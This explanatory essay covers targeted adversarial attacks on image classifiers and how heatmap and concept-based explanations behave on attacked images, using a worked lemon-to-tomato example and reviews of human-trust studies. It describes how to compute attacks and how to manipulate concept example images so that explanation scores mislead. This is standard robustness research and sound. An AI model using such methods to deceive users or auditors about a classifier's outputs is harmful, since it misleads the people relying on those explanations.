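# Targeted adversarial attacks and explanations that follow the attacker's class

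## Targeted attacks, heatmaps and concept-based explanations

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image one class, such as "zebra" or "fire truck", from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass the image through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, and the last layer gives every class a score. The classifier outputs the class with the highest score.

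A targeted adversarial attack adds a small change to an image, computed to make the network output a class chosen by the attacker, called the target class. The changed image is the attacked input. Its true class is the one a person would give it, which the attack doesn't change. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) were the first to show that this works, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that a network classified correctly, added changes that a person can hardly see, and got the output "ostrich" for every example they printed.

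People who rely on a classifier often want to know the reason for its output. Researchers have built many methods to explain outputs, from heatmaps that mark the important parts of an image to lists of concepts such as "striped". Attacked inputs are awkward for all of these methods, because the output to be explained doesn't match what people see in the image. For example, the classifier may output "banana" for a picture that still shows a fire truck.

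### The attack as a search

Write f for the classifier, x for the image, t for the target class and d for the change. The attacker searches for a small d such that

f(x + d) = t.

Szegedy and colleagues framed the attack as finding the shortest perturbation d that makes the network predict the target class t while keeping every pixel within the valid range of brightness. Perturbations found this way are far more effective than random noise. When they added noise to handwritten digits until the digits were hardly readable, the network still classified about half of them correctly. It classified none of the attacked digits correctly, although those had changed much less.

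Calling a change to an image "small" requires a way to measure it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the usual choices: the number of pixels that change, the straight-line distance between the two images, or the largest change to any single pixel. They don't claim that any of these matches human perception perfectly. The last one, the L∞ distance, is the most convenient for explaining how an attack runs, because it lets each pixel change by up to ε regardless of how much the others change.

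The standard method under such a budget is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack. It needs a loss J(x, t), a number that is large when the network gives class t a low probability. The gradient ∇J lists, for every pixel, how the loss would respond to a slight brightening of that pixel. The attacker starts at the original image, or at a random point near it, and repeats one update:

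x′ ← Π[ x′ − α · sign(∇J(x′, t)) ].

Each pixel moves by a fixed amount α in whichever direction lowers the loss for the target class. The projection Π then returns any pixel that has left its allowed range to the nearest allowed value. For example, if a pixel starts at 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, its allowed range is 92 to 108, and a step that takes it to 109 is corrected to 108. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used ten steps of size 1 when ε was 8.

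The sign of the update is easy to get wrong. An untargeted attack only has to make the output differ from the true class y, so it increases the loss for y by adding the gradient step, x′ + α · sign(∇J(x′, y)). A targeted attack decreases the loss for the target class t, so it subtracts the step. Kurakin and colleagues print both versions with the correct signs, and Carlini and Wagner and *AutoAugment Input Transformation for Highly Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) also use a minus sign for the target class. *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) states in words that a targeted attack moves against the gradient of the target's loss. But in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024), whose experiments are all targeted, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues print a plus sign with the target class in both of their iterative formulas. With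 an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy, that update would move the image away from the target class, so an attack copied from these formulas would fail. They ran their own attacks with an existing software library, so the error is probably confined to the printed formulas.

The same update also explains why an attack has two effects on the scores. Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of t. If S(c) is the score of class c and p(c) its probability, the downhill direction works out as

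−∇J(x, t) = ∇S(t) − Σ p(c) · ∇S(c),

where the sum runs over all classes. At the start of an attack the network usually gives the true class y a probability near 1, which leaves roughly ∇S(t) − ∇S(y). So the attack widens the gap between the two scores. It can do this by raising the target's score (promotion), by lowering the true class's score (suppression), or by some mixture, and the formula doesn't fix the proportions.

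An attack can also succeed through different changes to the same image. Mądry and colleagues restarted the untargeted form of their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, but the solutions the researchers compared were about as far apart as random points in the allowed range.

Carlini and Wagner treat untargeted attacks as strictly weaker, since any targeted attack that succeeds also changes the output. The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target, and they report results for a random wrong class, the easiest class and the hardest. Targeted attacks are useful for studying explanations because each has a definite second class whose evidence an explanation might cite. However, published success rates may not measure how often an attack reaches its target. Kurakin and colleagues report that their iterative attack toward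 the least likely class causes more than 99% of images to be misclassified, but that figure includes any image that ends up in a third class.

### Heatmaps

An explanation of a classifier's output has three ingredients, which Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, write out for heatmaps as

s = g(x, M, m).

Here x is the image, M is the model, and m is the explained class, meaning the class whose score the explanation should account for. The definition lets m be chosen independently of the model's output, so one can request a heatmap for "zebra" on a picture of a truck. Gu and Tresp note that m does not have to be the true class or the most likely one.

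The simplest heatmap is the gradient map of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. If the score were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network isn't a weighted sum, but close to a given image one can approximate it by one, with the weights

w = ∂S(m)/∂x.

The map shows the absolute value of w at each pixel (for colour images, the largest of the three channels). A small change to a bright pixel would move the score more than the same change to a dark one. The attacker does nearly the same calculation, also taking a derivative with respect to the pixels, but uses it to alter the image rather than to draw a map.

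Class activation maps work higher up in the network. The last convolutional layer of an image network consists of channels, each of which is a coarse grid that records where in the image some visual pattern occurs. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that average each channel over the grid and compute the class score as a weighted sum of the averages. If Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of channel k at position (i, j), and w(k, m) is its weight for class m, then the map is

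L(i, j) = Σₖ w(k, m) · Aₖ(i, j).

The map's values add up over all positions to the class score (up to a constant factor), so the map divides the score among positions. On one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea to other architectures. It replaces w(k, m) with the average derivative of the class score with respect to channel k and sets negative values in the map to zero, so the map leaves out whatever counts against the explained class.

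Both kinds of map are still standard teaching material. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) covers them in consecutive sections, though it uses "target class" to mean the class being explained, not the class an attacker chose.

Heatmaps differ in how much they depend on the explained class, m. For a picture of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM highlighted only the cat when m was "cat" and only the dog when m was "dog". Guided backpropagation, a refinement of the gradient map, produced almost the same map for both classes. A map that hardly changes with m can't show which class the evidence supports, with or without an attack.

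A more general complaint about heatmaps, made by Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) in *CRAFT*, is that they show "where" the important part of an image is but not "what" about it matters. A bright patch on an animal's flank doesn't reveal whether the stripes, the colour or the outline mattered. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested whether people could tell from heatmaps what a network relied on. They trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, used accuracy on caption-free pictures to work out whether each network relied more on the picture or the caption, and showed heatmaps to 50 people. The heatmaps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

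### Concept-based methods

Concept-based methods try to supply the "what". Most of them start from a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the activations a(x) of one layer and estimates whether a concept is present:

p(concept) = σ(w · a(x) + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To train the probe, one needs images that show the concept and images that don't; the network itself stays fixed. The number that comes out is a concept readout. Kim and colleagues found that probes for colours were accurate at every layer, while probes for objects and other complex concepts improved toward the top. High accuracy shows that the information is there in the layer. Whether the network uses it to choose a class is a separate matter.

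A concept activation vector is the direction of such a probe: the vector v at right angles to the boundary between the concept examples and the rest, pointing to the concept side. Kim and colleagues built an importance test on it, TCAV. Let h(a, k) be the function that the remaining layers compute, from activations a to the score of class k. The sensitivity of class k to the concept, for one image, is

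I(x) = ∇h(a(x), k) · v,

which is positive if a small push in the concept's direction would raise the class score. The TCAV score is the fraction of images of class k for which I(x) is positive. Since any set of images, even a random one, yields some vector, they repeat the procedure with different random counterexamples, typically 500 times, and keep only concepts whose scores differ reliably from 0.5.

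A concept can be present in an image without being important to a class score. For example, an image can be full of stripes while its "fire truck" score is insensitive to them. The readout v · a(x) measures presence, as how far the activations lie along the concept's direction, and does not depend on the class. The sensitivity I(x) measures importance to class k and would be different for another class. The images of class k are also defined in two ways. Kim and colleagues use the images labelled k, while later users of the method often use those that the network assigns to k. This ambiguity does no harm on ordinary images, but an attacked input belongs to one class by the first definition and to another by the second.

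Matrix factorization finds concepts without anyone naming them in advance. Fel and colleagues collect the images that a network assigns to a class, cut them into crops, and stack the activations of the crops into a matrix A, one row per crop. They then look for two smaller matrices with no negative entries such that

A ≈ U Wᵀ.

Each column of W is a concept direction, and each row of U records how much of each concept a crop contains. People name the concepts afterwards by looking at the crops with the highest values. For a new image x, the readout is the set of non-negative coefficients u that bring u Wᵀ as close as possible to a(x). It omits any part of a(x) that the stored concepts can't reproduce. Mikriukov and colleagues also use principal component analysis, which allows negative values. They describe it as requiring less computation but being less interpretable. *Sparks of Explainability*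 (2025) presents the non-negative version again for large vision models.

In an example from Fel and colleagues that involves no attacker, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". Their method traced the output to the concepts "dirt", which is common in pictures of that class, and "ski pants", which people often wear to clear snow with a shovel. If that is right, the explanation is faithful because it correctly identifies the evidence the network used, even though that evidence was for the wrong class.

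Attribute predictors are networks trained to output concepts alongside the class. For a photograph of a bird, one branch gives the species and another gives attributes such as wing colour and beak shape:

c = g(x), y = f(x).

The branches usually share their lower layers, but the network doesn't use the predicted attributes to predict the species, so the attributes describe the bird without explaining the prediction. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that correcting a mistaken attribute by hand therefore leaves the predicted species unchanged.

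In a concept bottleneck model they are the route. The model first predicts the concepts and then computes the class from them alone:

y = f(g(x)).

Koh and colleagues trained such models on 112 attributes and 200 bird species. The version that learned both stages together misclassified 19.9% of birds, compared with 17.5% for a standard network and 16.2% for one with attributes as a side output. The jointly trained version got 3.1% of the attributes wrong, while linear probes on the standard network got 9.3% wrong. Because the original annotations were noisy, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so all crows have black wings in the training data even if a given photograph doesn't show them. A model can do well on such labels by recognizing the species and predicting the attributes assigned to it.

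Newer versions don't need hand-made concept labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes one in which a language model proposes the concepts and a model of image–text similarity supplies the training signal. It also describes a weakness called leakage, in which continuous concept values carry additional information that the second stage may come to rely on instead of the concepts. The formula then still holds, because the class depends only on the concept values, but those values no longer mean what their names suggest.

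### Where an attacker can intervene

The attacks described so far aim to change the classifier's output and do not alter the explanation method. If the explanation changes, the change may be correct, because the output it explains has changed too.

Other attacks change the explanation while leaving the model's output the same. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, review several such attacks on heatmaps, in which a small change to the image or the model produces a very different map. Mikriukov and colleagues cite work that similarly alters concept representations by changing the image. A changed explanation is much harder to justify in these cases, because there is no new output for it to explain.

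Brown and Kvinge's own attack alters the example images that define a concept, leaving the classifier and the images under study unchanged. Each concept vector depends on a few dozen such examples, which many users may share, and small changes to them change the vector's direction. Brown and Kvinge measured the importance of "striped" for the class "zebra" in four layers of a standard network, using the average sensitivity instead of the fraction of positive sensitivities. The scores lay between 0.66 and 0.90 with clean examples, and between 0.17 and 0.44 after the attack. Altered pictures of corgis also made the irrelevant concept "corgi" appear to matter for the class "honeycomb". Altered examples computed on one network lowered the "striped" scores in two networks of other designs, in all but one of the layers tested.

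Repeating the test with new counterexamples gives little protection, because the altered concept images are the same in every run; Brown and Kvinge used 70 different sets of counterexamples. They also report that adding random noise to the concept images lowers the scores, and conclude that these methods are brittle even without an attacker. Their numbers only partly support this conclusion, since the drop is large in one layer (0.90 to 0.62), modest in another (0.69 to 0.61), and within the margin of error in the other two.

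The counterexamples are a weak point of their own. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, call the choice of non-concept images "rather arbitrary", and one of the simpler recipes for a concept vector makes it plain why this matters:

v = (mean activation of concept images) − (mean activation of non-concept images).

The second mean affects the vector as much as the first. A "striped" vector computed against photographs of landscapes will differ from one computed against random noise, and neither choice is the correct one. Schnoor and colleagues showed that manipulating the vector could raise or lower the sensitivities of whole classes and so push TCAV scores toward 0 or 1. They present this as a worst case. They manipulated the vector in activation space, and they don't show that a plausible set of ordinary images would distort the scores as much.

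In studies of attacks on the output, the concept vectors should come from clean images and stay fixed while the input changes. If a researcher refits them or picks new counterexamples for the attacked images, a lower score for "striped" could come from the attack or from the new vector, and the researcher can't tell which from the score alone.

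## Which class an explanation explains, and which it should

Even with fixed concept vectors, an explanation can change for a reason unrelated to the network's activations. Most tools explain whichever class the model outputs, and a successful attack changes that class from the true one to the target. A user who compares the explanations from before and after the attack is therefore comparing answers to two different questions, such as "why a lemon?" and "why a tomato?", about two different inputs.

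### Four explanations of one attack

Write E(x, c) for the explanation of input x when c is the explained class. If y is the true class, t the target class and d the attacker's change, one attack has four explanations:

- E(x, y), the clean input explained for the true class
- E(x, t), the clean input explained for the target class
- E(x + d, y), the attacked input explained for the true class
- E(x + d, t), the attacked input explained for the target class

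Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, drew class activation maps for "badger" and "computer" on a photograph of a badger, before and after an attack changed its predicted label to "computer". The "badger" maps showed that the attack weakened the region that had mattered most for that class, while the "computer" maps showed that it strengthened the region that already counted toward "computer" in the clean photograph.

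A tool that always explains the output shows only E(x, y) and E(x + d, t). The difference between them has two parts:

E(x + d, t) − E(x, y) = [E(x, t) − E(x, y)] + [E(x + d, t) − E(x, t)].

The left-hand bracket compares explanations of different classes for the same input. Any difference in the right-hand bracket comes from what the attack did inside the network, because the class being explained stays the same.

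An explanation follows the target class if the pixels or concepts it cites for the attacked input count toward t rather than y. The control is E(x, t), the target-class explanation of the clean input. The explanation follows t because the class being explained changed, to the extent that E(x, t) already cites the same pixels or concepts, and because the internal evidence changed, to the extent that E(x + d, t) differs from E(x, t).

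### A lemon that becomes a tomato

Take an invented model with two classes and four concepts: oval, sphere, yellow and red. Each class score is a weighted sum of the concept readouts. In the order just given, the weights are (2, 0, 1, 0) for lemon and (0, 2, 0, 1) for tomato. A photograph of a lemon produces the readouts (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1). After a small targeted attack the photograph looks the same to a person, but the readouts are (0.3, 0.9, 0.8, 0.4). The scores are:

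clean: lemon 2 · 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7, tomato 2 · 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3

attacked: lemon 2 · 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.4, tomato 2 · 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2

An explanation of a score lists what each concept adds to it, which is the weight times the readout.

| Input | Explained class | Oval | Sphere | Yellow | Red | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Lemon | 1.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Clean | Tomato | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
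| Attacked | Lemon | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Attacked | Tomato | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.2 |

Under the attack, the explanation from a tool that explains the output changes from "oval and yellow" to "sphere and red". But the control already lists sphere and red, in the same order, because no other concept has any weight for tomato. The attack changed the amounts, raising sphere from 0.2 to 1.8 and red from 0.1 to 0.4.

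Gu and Tresp point out that researchers usually rescale each heatmap to its own range before drawing it, so two maps can look alike when their values differ greatly. If the tomato explanations are rescaled so that the top concept in each gets the value 1, red gets 0.5 in the control and 0.22 after the attack. Red then seems to have lost importance, although its contribution quadrupled. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing all four maps by the largest value in any of them.

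The two lemon explanations show the suppression, as oval falls from 1.8 to 0.6 while yellow hardly changes. In total, the tomato score rises by 1.9 and the lemon score falls by 1.3, so lemon's lead of 2.4 becomes a lead of 0.8 for tomato. Lemon still has 1.4 points of support after the attack, but a tool that explains only the output class does not show this support.

How much of the change is due to the question depends on whether the question or the input is changed first. The equation above changes the question first. One could equally change the input first, going through E(x + d, y), and the evidence part would then be the fall in oval and yellow instead of the rise in sphere and red. Reporting all four explanations avoids having to choose an order.

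An attack that only suppresses is the extreme case. Suppose the attacked readouts were (0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.1). Lemon would score 0.2 and tomato 0.3, so the model would output "tomato" and the tool would cite sphere and red. This explanation would be identical to the control, so it would follow the target class entirely because the tool was explaining a different class.

Sensitivity-based explanations for a given class can also be the same before and after an attack. In this model, increasing the sphere readout raises the tomato score at a rate of 2 whatever the image shows, so the sensitivities for tomato are (0, 2, 0, 1) before and after any attack. A deep network isn't linear, so its sensitivities can change, but measuring by how much requires the control.

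Concept readouts don't depend on the explained class, so with a fixed concept vector, the rise in the sphere readout can only come from the activations. But some concept methods still require choosing a class. Fel and colleagues find concepts separately for each class, so a tool that looks up the concepts of the output class would use tomato concepts to describe anything the network classifies as a tomato.

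A researcher who ran the attack can compute all four explanations. A user has only the attacked input, and doesn't know that there was an attack or which class it displaced. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) compares clean and attacked explanations for both classes, and finds that it is hard to attack the model without changing at least one of them. In the lemon example it would be impossible, since each explanation adds up to its class's score. Someone defending a model has a similar problem to the user, because they can't make this comparison without knowing the target class in advance. The paper's defence therefore considers every wrong class, weighted by the probability the model gives it.

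### The argument for citing the target class

If the model calls the lemon a tomato, should the explanation cite sphere and red? The argument that it should runs as follows:

1. An explanation should report what the model used to reach its output, whether or not the output is right.
2. On the attacked input, the output is the target class.
3. If a model gives different outputs for two nearly identical inputs, it used different things in the two cases.
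4. What it used on the attacked input is evidence for the target class.
5. So the explanation of the attacked input should cite evidence for the target class.

The usual support for premise 1 is Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They separate faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning) from plausibility (how convincing it is to people). An explanation can have either one without the other. For example, a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote may convince readers even if its output has no connection to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg want tests of faithfulness not to use correct labels, since it should be possible to explain a wrong prediction as well as a right one. By that standard, nobody should mark down an explanation of the attacked photograph for failing to mention a lemon.

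Experiments also support keeping the two separate. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tests ways of training models so that their explanations match the regions people consider relevant. One training objective could make models more robust to misleading shortcuts and more reliant on the foreground, while lowering the measured fidelity of their explanations.

Premise 3 is more doubtful. It follows from what Jacovi and Goldberg call the prediction assumption, which is that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. They present this as an assumption other researchers rely on and leave open whether it is true. A model can also change its output when two scores are nearly tied, even if almost nothing inside it has changed.

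Gu and Tresp apply the same idea to attacks. They argue that the heatmap should reflect the different decision the network makes after an attack, so they reject the view that a heatmap has an advantage if it still marks the object, as most of the maps in their experiment did. As an argument about heatmaps, this seems to me only partly right. They conclude that the maps before and after the attack should differ, which is weaker than statement 5 and would also be true of a random map.

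Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, turned the idea into a test for text classifiers. They alter a text slightly until the model's output changes, then compare how the explanation ranks the words before and after:

distance = 1 − (τ + 1)/2.

Here τ is a rank correlation, so the distance is 0 for identical rankings, 0.5 for unrelated ones and 1 for reversed ones. They consider a large distance necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They measured the distance on film reviews in which they had replaced words with near-synonyms. LIME and SHAP, which estimate a word's importance by running the model on altered texts, scored 0.74 and 0.71, and the plain gradient scored 0.17.

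These scores may largely reflect a change in which class is explained. Manna and Sett define a word's importance relative to the predicted class, so the explained class switches when the prediction does. In a two-class task, a word that counts for "positive" counts against "negative". Switching the explained class would therefore reverse the ranking in an explanation with plus and minus signs, even if the review stayed the same. It would not reverse the ranking in an explanation that uses only absolute values, like the original gradient map. The scores fit this pattern, and so does the drop for LIME and SHAP (to 0.64 and 0.62) on news articles, where there are more than two classes. Manna and Sett's distance measure leaves out the control, which would be the explanation of the original text for the new class.

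Premise 4 is too narrow, because the model also used evidence against the target class. Gu and Tresp themselves note that a decision depends on the difference between scores. For tomato minus lemon, the contributions are:

sphere +1.8, red +0.4, yellow −0.8, oval −0.6, total +0.8.

If the model turns scores into probabilities with a softmax, the probability of tomato is 69%. With a lemon score of zero, it would be 90%. So yellow and oval affected the output by making it less certain. A faithful explanation of the tomato score cites only sphere and red, but a faithful explanation of the choice between the two classes also cites yellow and oval as reasons against tomato. Gu and Tresp set negative differences to zero, so their maps omit these reasons.

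Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation is strictly faithful, and propose measuring degrees of faithfulness, possibly for different regions of the input space. A method might then be faithful enough on ordinary photographs but not on attacked ones, so it can't be judged by its results on clean images alone.

### The demand for stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that similar inputs should not lead to substantially different explanations. An explanation that is valid for one input should hold roughly for its neighbours, and people may want to use it as a simple stand-in for the model nearby. They measure instability at x as the largest value of

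‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

over all inputs x′ within a small distance of x. In one example, a tiny change to a photograph of a bull mastiff left the output the same and moved its probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient map looked very different.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask for stability only under changes that hardly affect the prediction, so their demand does not contradict Gu and Tresp, even though an attacked input is also close to the clean one. The results in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise concern changes that nearly preserve the prediction. In many networks the output is a piecewise linear function of the input. The gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at the edges, so a gradient map can change abruptly while the output barely changes.

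The formula, however, takes the largest change over all neighbours, including any that the model misclassifies. A method that faithfully follows an attack can therefore get a bad stability score.

The formula also leaves the explained class unstated. Once that class is fixed, stability and following can coexist. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a bound for SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the input. If G is the largest gradient of the explained score and σ the size of the noise, then

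‖E(x + d, c) − E(x, c)‖ ≤ (G / 2σ) · ‖d‖.

This holds for each class c separately, so it does not limit how much E(x, y) and E(x, t) can differ. A tool can satisfy it and still switch from showing evidence for lemon to showing evidence for tomato when the output changes. But with enough noise, the target-class map of the attacked input has to stay close to the control, so it reveals little about what the attack did.

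Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether explanations should be stable when the model isn't, and answer that it depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to trace the output back to everything that influenced it, including noise. Someone who wants to understand the phenomenon being modelled needs the features that the model uses consistently in the neighbourhood, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model. For the lemon, this would favour oval and yellow. Advocates of faithfulness would object that such an explanation hides the model's instability from the people who most need to know about it. One could make the model more stable instead, but *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) found a trade-off between stable explanations and accurate predictions.

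Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) also conclude, in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, that the choice of explanation depends on its purpose. They compare two ways of calculating Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its input features. "Interventional" values credit only the features the model uses, while "observational" values also credit features correlated with those. For instance, only the observational values gave any importance to body mass index in a mortality model built without it.

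In a simulation with loan applicants, resetting the features that the interventional values ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default much more than resetting those that the observational values ranked highest. In a simulation with 1,000 genes, 40 of which determined the response to a drug, the observational values found more of the 40 than the interventional values did. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend being true to the model in the first case and true to the data in the second.

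Both calculations divide up the model's output, so for the attacked lemon both would explain "tomato". The phrase "true to the data" is therefore not a reason to cite the true class. The observational values also rely on correlations found in ordinary data, and an attack can produce combinations of readouts that ordinary lemons don't have.

### People who see explanations of wrong outputs

Explanations are also supposed to help people, and a person looking at the attacked photograph needs to notice that the output is wrong. An explanation that supports "tomato" might make this harder. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, point out that an explanation that fits the wrong output can increase a person's confidence in it. An explanation that fits the true class matches the image but not the output, so "Tomato,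 because it is yellow and oval" would make most people suspicious. Vadillo and colleagues expect that an attacker could fool experts only with an explanation ambiguous enough to suit both classes, but that almost anything might work on a user with no expertise.

The most direct evidence comes from *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021). In this study, 320 lay people judged whether a classifier's outputs were correct on a mixture of ordinary and attacked images. Everyone saw the model's output and confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images from the output class. The participants didn't know that some images had been attacked.

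On attacked images of everyday things and animals, the similar training images helped most. People who saw them judged 75% of the outputs correctly, about 4 points more than people who saw only the confidence. This explanation follows the output class by design, since it shows only examples of that class. It seems to have helped because people could see that the examples didn't match the image. For example, when the model called a bee-eater a lorikeet, the lorikeets in the examples had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the image lacked.

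On attacked images of dogs, both heatmaps and similar images tended to make people accept the wrong breed, and people did best when they saw only the model's confidence. The heatmaps marked broad areas of the body, and the dogs in the similar images often looked almost the same as the attacked one. So an explanation that cites the wrong class can expose an error if the person knows enough to compare it with the image.

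Studies of classifier errors not caused by an attacker have mixed results, partly because they set people different tasks. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), 150 crowd workers tried to guess which wrong label a classifier had given, and heatmaps lowered their accuracy by roughly 10%. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (2021), which used unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, heatmaps improved people's predictions of the classifier's output about four times as much as example images did.

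People may also fail to notice that an explanation is bad. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) found that faulty heatmaps did not significantly reduce trust in a model that guessed ages from faces, even when the guess was inaccurate. In an example from *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022), all six people who saw no explanation rejected the label "cab" for a tow truck, while three of the six who saw one accepted it. This is much weaker evidence, because the example was chosen to illustrate how explanations can mislead.

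Jacovi and Goldberg reply that helping people is a different goal from being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with it, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues tested something close to this, a heatmap from a separate program that marks the most noticeable object and ignores the classifier. Over all the images of everyday things and animals, people who saw this heatmap were right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for those who saw Grad-CAM.

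This reply keeps the definition of faithfulness intact, but it doesn't help the person who accepts the wrong dog breed. Showing that person the evidence for and against the answer might help. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with a language model's answers to science problems that were too hard for most of the participants. With no explanation, people accepted 60% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. When the explanation argued only for the answer, they accepted 74% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones. With arguments for and against, they accepted 68% and 47%, the lowest acceptance of wrong answers in the study. A summary of the model's reasoning also improved on no explanation, with 66% and 51%. But each group had only 25 people, who judged four wrong answers each, so the drop from 54%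 to 47% could easily be chance.

For the attacked lemon, a two-sided explanation would list sphere and red as evidence for "tomato", and yellow and oval as evidence for "lemon". But it needs a second class, and the user doesn't know the true one. The obvious candidate is the class with the second-highest score, but a targeted attack may not leave the true class in second place.

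## What heatmaps show on attacked images

Experiments with heatmaps on attacked images seem to contradict each other. In some, the heatmap hardly changes when the output does, and in others it fades or moves. Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments compare different pairs among the four explanations of an attack. Most date from 2016 to 2021 and used convolutional networks, and many rely on a few printed examples.

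### Maps that stay on the object

Gu and Tresp used three methods to attack photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They drew each heatmap for the class predicted by VGG16, a convolutional network, so they compared a map for the true class on the clean image with a map for a wrong class on the attacked image. With every existing heatmap method they tried, the two maps were "visually the same". They judged this by eye and gave no measure of similarity.

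Researchers looked for the cause in guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. For photographs of objects from several classes, its maps for two of those classes marked almost exactly the same pixels. The maps' average values could differ by up to about 80%, but the usual rescaling hides this difference.

Their remedy is to subtract one class's map from the other's. If s(k) and s(m) are the maps for classes k and m, and Σ adds up all the values in a map, the new map for class k is

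max(0, s(k)/Σs(k) − s(m)/Σs(m)).

The new heatmap method divides a gradient map by the sum of its values rather than by the largest value, which is often an outlier. It also treats red, green and blue separately, since otherwise a whole colour channel could drop out of the result. For a photograph of a vulture, the resulting map marked the head when the attack failed and the wings when the attack changed the output to "kite".

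To test whether the marked pixels mattered, Gu and Tresp altered the pixels of attacked images in the order each heatmap ranked them and recorded how often the network returned to the right class. Following the new maps' rankings restored more accuracy than following the others', which is some evidence that the new maps identify pixels the attack depended on. However, altering pixels could also break a finely tuned attack without removing the features the network associated with a kite, and altering too many destroys the image of the vulture as well.

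The remedy can hide a large difference in support between two classes. Dividing by the sum removes the difference in averages that Gu and Tresp found and keeps only differences in how each class distributes importance over the pixels. If two classes distribute it in the same proportions, the subtraction leaves a blank map, even if one class has ten times the support of the other.

A map for the true class can stay in place too. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat until VGG16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still located the two animals, and they concluded that Grad-CAM is robust to attacks. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, but the evidence for a dog may have remained. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so a 46-point lead for "airliner" would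 produce the same figure even if the score for "boxer" had not fallen.

The two animals' scores changed even though each heatmap stayed on its animal. "Boxer" started ahead of "tiger cat" and ended almost 9 points behind it, so at least one of the two scores changed by more than 4 points.

In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) ran an ordinary targeted attack on about 5,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the Grad-CAM maps for the original class before and after. The overlap was 0.77, where 1 means identical maps. The error in locating the object from the map barely rose, from 66.7% to 67.7%.

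*Eigen-CAM* (2020) presents a map that doesn't use the class scores. On two attacked photographs, this map stayed almost identical while Grad-CAM's changed. The paper concludes that attacks affect the final classifying layers more than the layers before them. That doesn't follow, because a map of the main pattern in the activations can miss a small change that has a large effect on the scores.

### Removing the attack one square at a time

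Xu and colleagues studied what each part of the attacker's change does. They divided the image into squares of 13 by 13 pixels, removed the change from one square at a time, and recorded how the scores moved. Write S(x, c) for the score of class c on input x, and dᵢ for the part of the change d that lies in square i. Then

promotion = S(x + d, t) − S(x + d − dᵢ, t)

suppression = S(x + d − dᵢ, y) − S(x + d, y).

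Promotion is how much the target's score drops when the square returns to its original state, and suppression is how much the true class's score recovers. The log ratio

r = log₂(promotion / suppression)

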